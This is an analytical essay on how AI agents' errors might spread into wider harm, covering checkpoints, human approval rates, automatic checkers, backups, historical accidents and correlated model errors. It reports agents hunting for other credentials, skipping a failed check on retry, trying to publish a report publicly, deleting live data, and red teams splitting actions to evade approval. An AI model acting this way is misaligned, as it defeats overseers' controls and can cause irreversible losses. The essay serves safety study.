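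With the same number of checks, this rule gave more accurate answers than random or evenly spaced placement. The full system also chooses what kind of check to use at each step. It improved accuracy by 18.3% on average over no checking and spent 26.0% less on verification than a competing method that searches for good workflows. It also lets later steps proceed during a check and rolls them back if the check fails, which shortened the wait for a fully verified answer by up to 48.7%.

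Ro and colleagues measured correct answers, not harm, and used a small model for most of the work. The rule would have to be adapted for error chains, because an agent can do irreversible damage in the middle of a run. The most important step to check is the last one before the damage, not the last one of the run. The time-saving method doesn't work for irreversible damage, since nobody can roll back a permanent deletion. Checking the first step fits better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the decisive error in failed coding runs typically came early.

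People may also be better at reviewing plans than individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Users may reject many of those plans because they want something done differently rather than because they see a danger, but they seem to read the plans.

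### Is one broken link enough?

Hutchins and colleagues argued that a single mitigation breaks a kill chain. A single check breaks an agent's error chain if it is perfect and sits at a dominator, a step that every path to the harm passes through. A real check may miss the mistake or leave another path open.

Agents look for other routes when they are blocked. Anthropic describes one that met a login error and began searching settings files for other keys. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check and tried again with an option that skips the check. An obstacle can also make the outcome worse. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent at Anthropic tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

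Suppose the review before a deletion stops nine of the ten mistaken deletions, but three of the nine blocked agents then find a way to delete the volume without review. Four deletions go through instead of one, which raises the expected number of permanent losses from 0.5 to 2. Anthropic's automatic checker tells a blocked agent not to work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands the decision to a person.

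The person reviewing an agent's requests may not be paying much attention. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and later put the figure at 97%. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

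If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistaken deletions in the worked example, the company would expect 4.3 permanent losses instead of 5, with a 98.7% chance of at least one. The testers may have been less careful than professionals working on their own systems, since they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other figures also suggest that people get tired of frequent requests. For example, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

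*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows harmless ones and asks a person about the rest. That person could receive very few requests. The software company Cosmic reports that only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's study of agent use appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 300 actions would produce two or three requests.

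However, the sorting rule has to be accurate. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past human reviews to test what would have happened if a rule had skipped some of them. Reusing earlier decisions on identical cases and approving documentation changes without review would have avoided 8.5% of code reviews, and only about 1% of the skipped decisions would have come out differently. A rule for skipping short, supposedly low-risk passages of machine translation did much worse, since reviewers had edited about 63% of the passages it would have let through.

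A second checker adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks in sequence would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

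The checker can also make the same mistake as an overeager agent and read too much into a user's request. An earlier version of Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had given permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

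To reduce this risk, Anthropic shows the checker the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The checker did worse on overeager actions when it also saw those, possibly because the agent's account of its actions influenced the verdict. But without them, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

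### Removing the condition instead

A checkpoint leaves the dangerous action possible and relies on someone or something to refuse it every time. A company can instead remove a condition the harm requires. It can't directly control what an agent believes, but it can control which keys exist, how deletion works and where the backups are. The table applies this approach to the same 10,000 tasks, with illustrative success rates.

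| Change | Expected permanent losses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A review stops 90% of mistaken deletions | 0.5 | The reviewer approves out of habit, or has the same wrong information as the agent |
| The stray credential can't delete anything | 0 on this path | The agent finds another key, or its own key allows deletion |
| Deletions take effect after a delay, and someone cancels nine in ten mistaken ones | 0.5 | Nobody notices in time |
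| Separate backups raise the chance of recovery from 50% to 95% | 0.5 | The backup is out of date, or the agent can delete it too |

The last three changes require no approvals during a run. The delay and the backups also work for any path to deletion, including those the analyst missed, so they are a better first step than a checkpoint for most data that a company can restore.

Delays and backups protect against an agent's errors only to the extent that the agent can't interfere with them. PocketOS recovered its data from copies that Railway kept at another site. An agent with administrator rights might be able to shorten a delay or delete a backup, so doing either should require a credential that the agent can't reach.

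Combining two different kinds of safeguard can reduce risk much more than adding a second reviewer. If a review stops nine of the ten mistaken deletions and backups recover the data in 95% of the remaining cases, the company can expect 0.05 permanent losses in 10,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one falls to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the review and the backups fail independently. This is more plausible than for two reviewers of the same request, because a reviewer's tiredness doesn't affect whether a backup is up to date.

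Some harm can't be undone, such as an outsider reading a confidential document. A company can't always prevent such harm by removing permissions, because an agent that pays suppliers has to be able to make payments. The company can limit what the agent can read, cap what it can spend or hold its outgoing messages for an hour, but some irreversible actions will remain part of the task, and those are the best places for a human checkpoint. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Rare, clearly important requests may get more attention than frequent routine ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

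## Whether local damage can grow into catastrophe

Backups, delays and reviews protect a company from its own agents. A catastrophe, as defined earlier, is national in scale, mostly irreversible and felt far beyond the organisation that ran the agent. No agent accident described so far comes close. The argument that benign errors could still cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Agents gain access to systems that many people depend on.
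2. These systems depend on each other, so damage to one spreads to others.
3. Many agents are copies of the same model, so they make the same mistake at the same time.
4. The damage grows faster than people can respond.

Together these would explain the scale and spread of a catastrophe, but not why it would be irreversible. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that people can't repair most of the damage. Two accidents that didn't involve AI show how far ordinary errors can spread and how fully people could recover from them.

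### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's penalty order against the firm, the router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this code used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the code.

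In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the trades moved prices for other investors.

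Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but staff did not generally read such messages. Once the trouble started, Knight tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code on those servers too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

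### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) attributed its start to ordinary failings at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy and the bodies that oversaw the grid. FirstEnergy had not properly studied how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was, and had not controlled tree growth along its power lines. Its computers began to fail at 14:14, and its operators had no backup tools to show them the state of the grid. The regional coordinator, which might have warned them, was working partly from out-of-date data.

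At 15:05 the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed because they touched trees. The industry's rules allowed operators 30 minutes after a failure to prepare for the next one, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had to act. At 16:05:57 another major line shut down, and about six minutes later the northeastern grid had split into separate islands.

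The grid's protection against any single failure was not enough when several failures had the same cause. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, so it meets the conditions of scale and spread. It wasn't irreversible, because power came back within days, though parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for over a week. Knight's loss was too small to meet even the condition of scale.

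### What agents have in common with these cases

| Condition | Knight Capital | Blackout | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake | A technician missed a server | FirstEnergy neglected its trees | The PocketOS agent apparently mistook live data for test data |
| A warning that did not lead to a fix | 97 emails | Lines failed, but operators did not understand the danger | OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in May |
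| A shared cause | The same old code on every server | Trees along several lines | One model or credential behind many agents |
| No automatic stop | The router had no limit on its orders | The area had no adequate automatic way to shed demand | Railway deleted the volume without confirmation |
| A fast final phase | 45 minutes | About six minutes | Nine seconds at PocketOS |

Access to critical systems is missing from the table because there is less evidence for it. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in ordinary use, the deletion of a company's database. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into areas that are now too complex or costly for it, including defence and sensitive government work. But this is a forecast, and companies that run power grids can refuse to give agents live control.

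However, an agent may not need direct control of other systems to damage them. When a Claude model published a malicious package during an exercise, fifteen real systems installed it. An agent that maintains widely used software could also spread an unintentional error through updates that other organisations install automatically.

Damage can also spread between agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in 2026 after a year of red-teaming, adds seven kinds of failure to the company's earlier list. Most involve an attacker, but mistakes would also spread in some of the same ways. In one of the new kinds, an agent exaggerates its permissions to a coordinating agent that doesn't check them. The red teams also often saw a failure from the earlier list, in which text planted in an agent's memory affects its later sessions. If an agent mistakenly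 noted that a server holds only test data, the note would persist in the same way.

Microsoft's red teams also got past human approval by using sequences of steps where no single step clearly needed review, but the combined result did. The company recommends verifying agents' identities, breaking combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or have wide effects. These measures should also help against accidents. But the findings come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often mistakes spread in these ways.

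### The same mistake in many agents

Most of the evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from forecasting and trading experiments. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested groups of ten agents on 50 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

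N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten copies therefore count as only about 1.4. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. By the same formula, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.5.

Models from different companies may be more alike than this suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of the questions had probably leaked into the training data, and hard questions mislead most forecasters, so not all of the correlation reflects a shared flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, which suggests the problem may persist as models improve.

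Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied actions rather than answers. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations and isolated the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the asset's true value did not explain. If this part has variance σ² for one agent, its variance for the average of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

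Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more closely correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Similar behaviour can help or harm. In markets simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. The effect reversed when every trader repeatedly received false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, and with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers planted this commentary deliberately. A faulty data feed might have a similar effect, but they did not test one, and they leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance.

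Shared errors also weaken safeguards that depend on several agents checking each other. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and another agent oversees them. The paper warns that if all the agents use the same model, the 21 methods could amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models and including ordinary programs whose results don't depend on a language model.

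*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail together because they share a model from agents that fail together because they influence each other. Both causes may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, in which at least one agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Separating the agents would prevent only the failures caused by influence.

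### The arithmetic of many agents

Let F be the probability that one agent's run ends in harm. If N agents each do one run and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one harmful run is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ.

Bouke points out that cutting off communication between agents does not make their runs independent, because they may still share a model, an environment or a difficult task. If each of N agents fails with probability F and their runs are not independent, the probability that at least one fails can be anywhere from F to the smaller of 1 and NF. It is highest when the agents' failures overlap as little as possible. A shared cause moves it towards F, the value it takes when all the agents fail together or not at all.

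Suppose a hosting company has 1,000 agents, each doing one run a day for a different customer, and F is 0.001. In every row of the table, the company would average one harmful run a day.

| How the runs fail | Chance of any harm on a given day | Chance of at least 50 harmful runs that day |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Practically zero |
| On one day in 100, a bad update gives each agent a 10% chance of failing; on other days none fail | 1% | 1% |
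| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When agents' failures are linked, bad days are less common but much worse, even if the average number of failures is the same. If the company can restore 20 customers' data a day, it can easily keep up with independent failures. But a bad update harms about 100 customers at once and takes about five days to repair, and if all 1,000 agents fail together, the last customer waits 50 days. Those customers may also be unable to switch to a competitor if its agents made the same mistake. Simultaneous failures are therefore more likely to grow into catastrophe, because they can exhaust the staff, spare systems and alternative suppliers that would otherwise keep each failure local.

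A good safety record is also less reassuring when failures share a cause. In the bad-update example, the company has a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without harm, and might conclude that its agents are much safer than they are.

Installing updates on a few agents at a time helps only if a fault appears before the next group gets the update. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the stock exchange programme that needed the code did not start until 1 August, so Knight had little chance to notice the fault between stages.

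### Time to respond

In both historical accidents, people had time to act before the last phase, when damage spread faster than they could respond. Knight received its first email about the error about 90 minutes before the market opened. FirstEnergy's computers began failing nearly two hours before the final cascade, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. At OpenAI, staff had about two months to respond.

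Speed matters most when nobody has prepared an automatic response. The SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies, but not for the router.

A company could stop all its agents when their combined deletions exceed a set number per hour. This limit would still work if every agent shared the same false belief, because applying it doesn't require judging whether any single deletion was a mistake. It would have to be outside the agents' control, and it would not prevent a single, very damaging deletion.

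### Three views of the danger

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations group of 40 experts. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to losing control of AI. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that a local failure could spread across organisations and national borders. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

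The panel's warning supports the premise about spread, but honest mistakes are not its main concern. The panel sees neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but worries more that training can give agents their own goals and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions that came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. An agent that makes an honest mistake does not have a misaligned goal.

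Others think ordinary engineering can keep accidents local. Railway's Abdelwahab presented guardrails as the fix for agents that delete databases, and Shah and colleagues expect normal testing and safety measures to prevent most severe mistakes. Bouke found that the environment let an out-of-scope effect through in 20 of 22 incidents. This supports the view only weakly, because few incident reports cover blocked attempts.

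*AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like OpenAI's. The UN panel also found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions (UN News, 2026). These objections are strongest for agents that look for ways around a limit, and weaker for an agent that types the wrong disk name, because it won't try to defeat a separate backup.

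Stix and colleagues doubt that permissions will stay narrow. They argue that competition will push companies and governments to give AI more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction, with or without misalignment, could cause a loss of control. So in addition to minimal permissions, they recommend emergency plans and checks for failures that could cascade between systems. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

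A third group considers deliberate misalignment or misuse the greater danger. Shah and colleagues hold this view, and OpenAI has moved towards it in explaining its own incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says OpenAI first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An agent trying to get past safeguards can choose the weakest one, hide its actions and try again, whereas a benign error reaches many systems only if existing connections and shared faults carry it there.

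The third view has the stronger case on irreversible catastrophe, because a benign error would have to both spread widely and prevent recovery without anything directing it. But benign errors can cause costly disruption on a national scale, as they did in the 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI.
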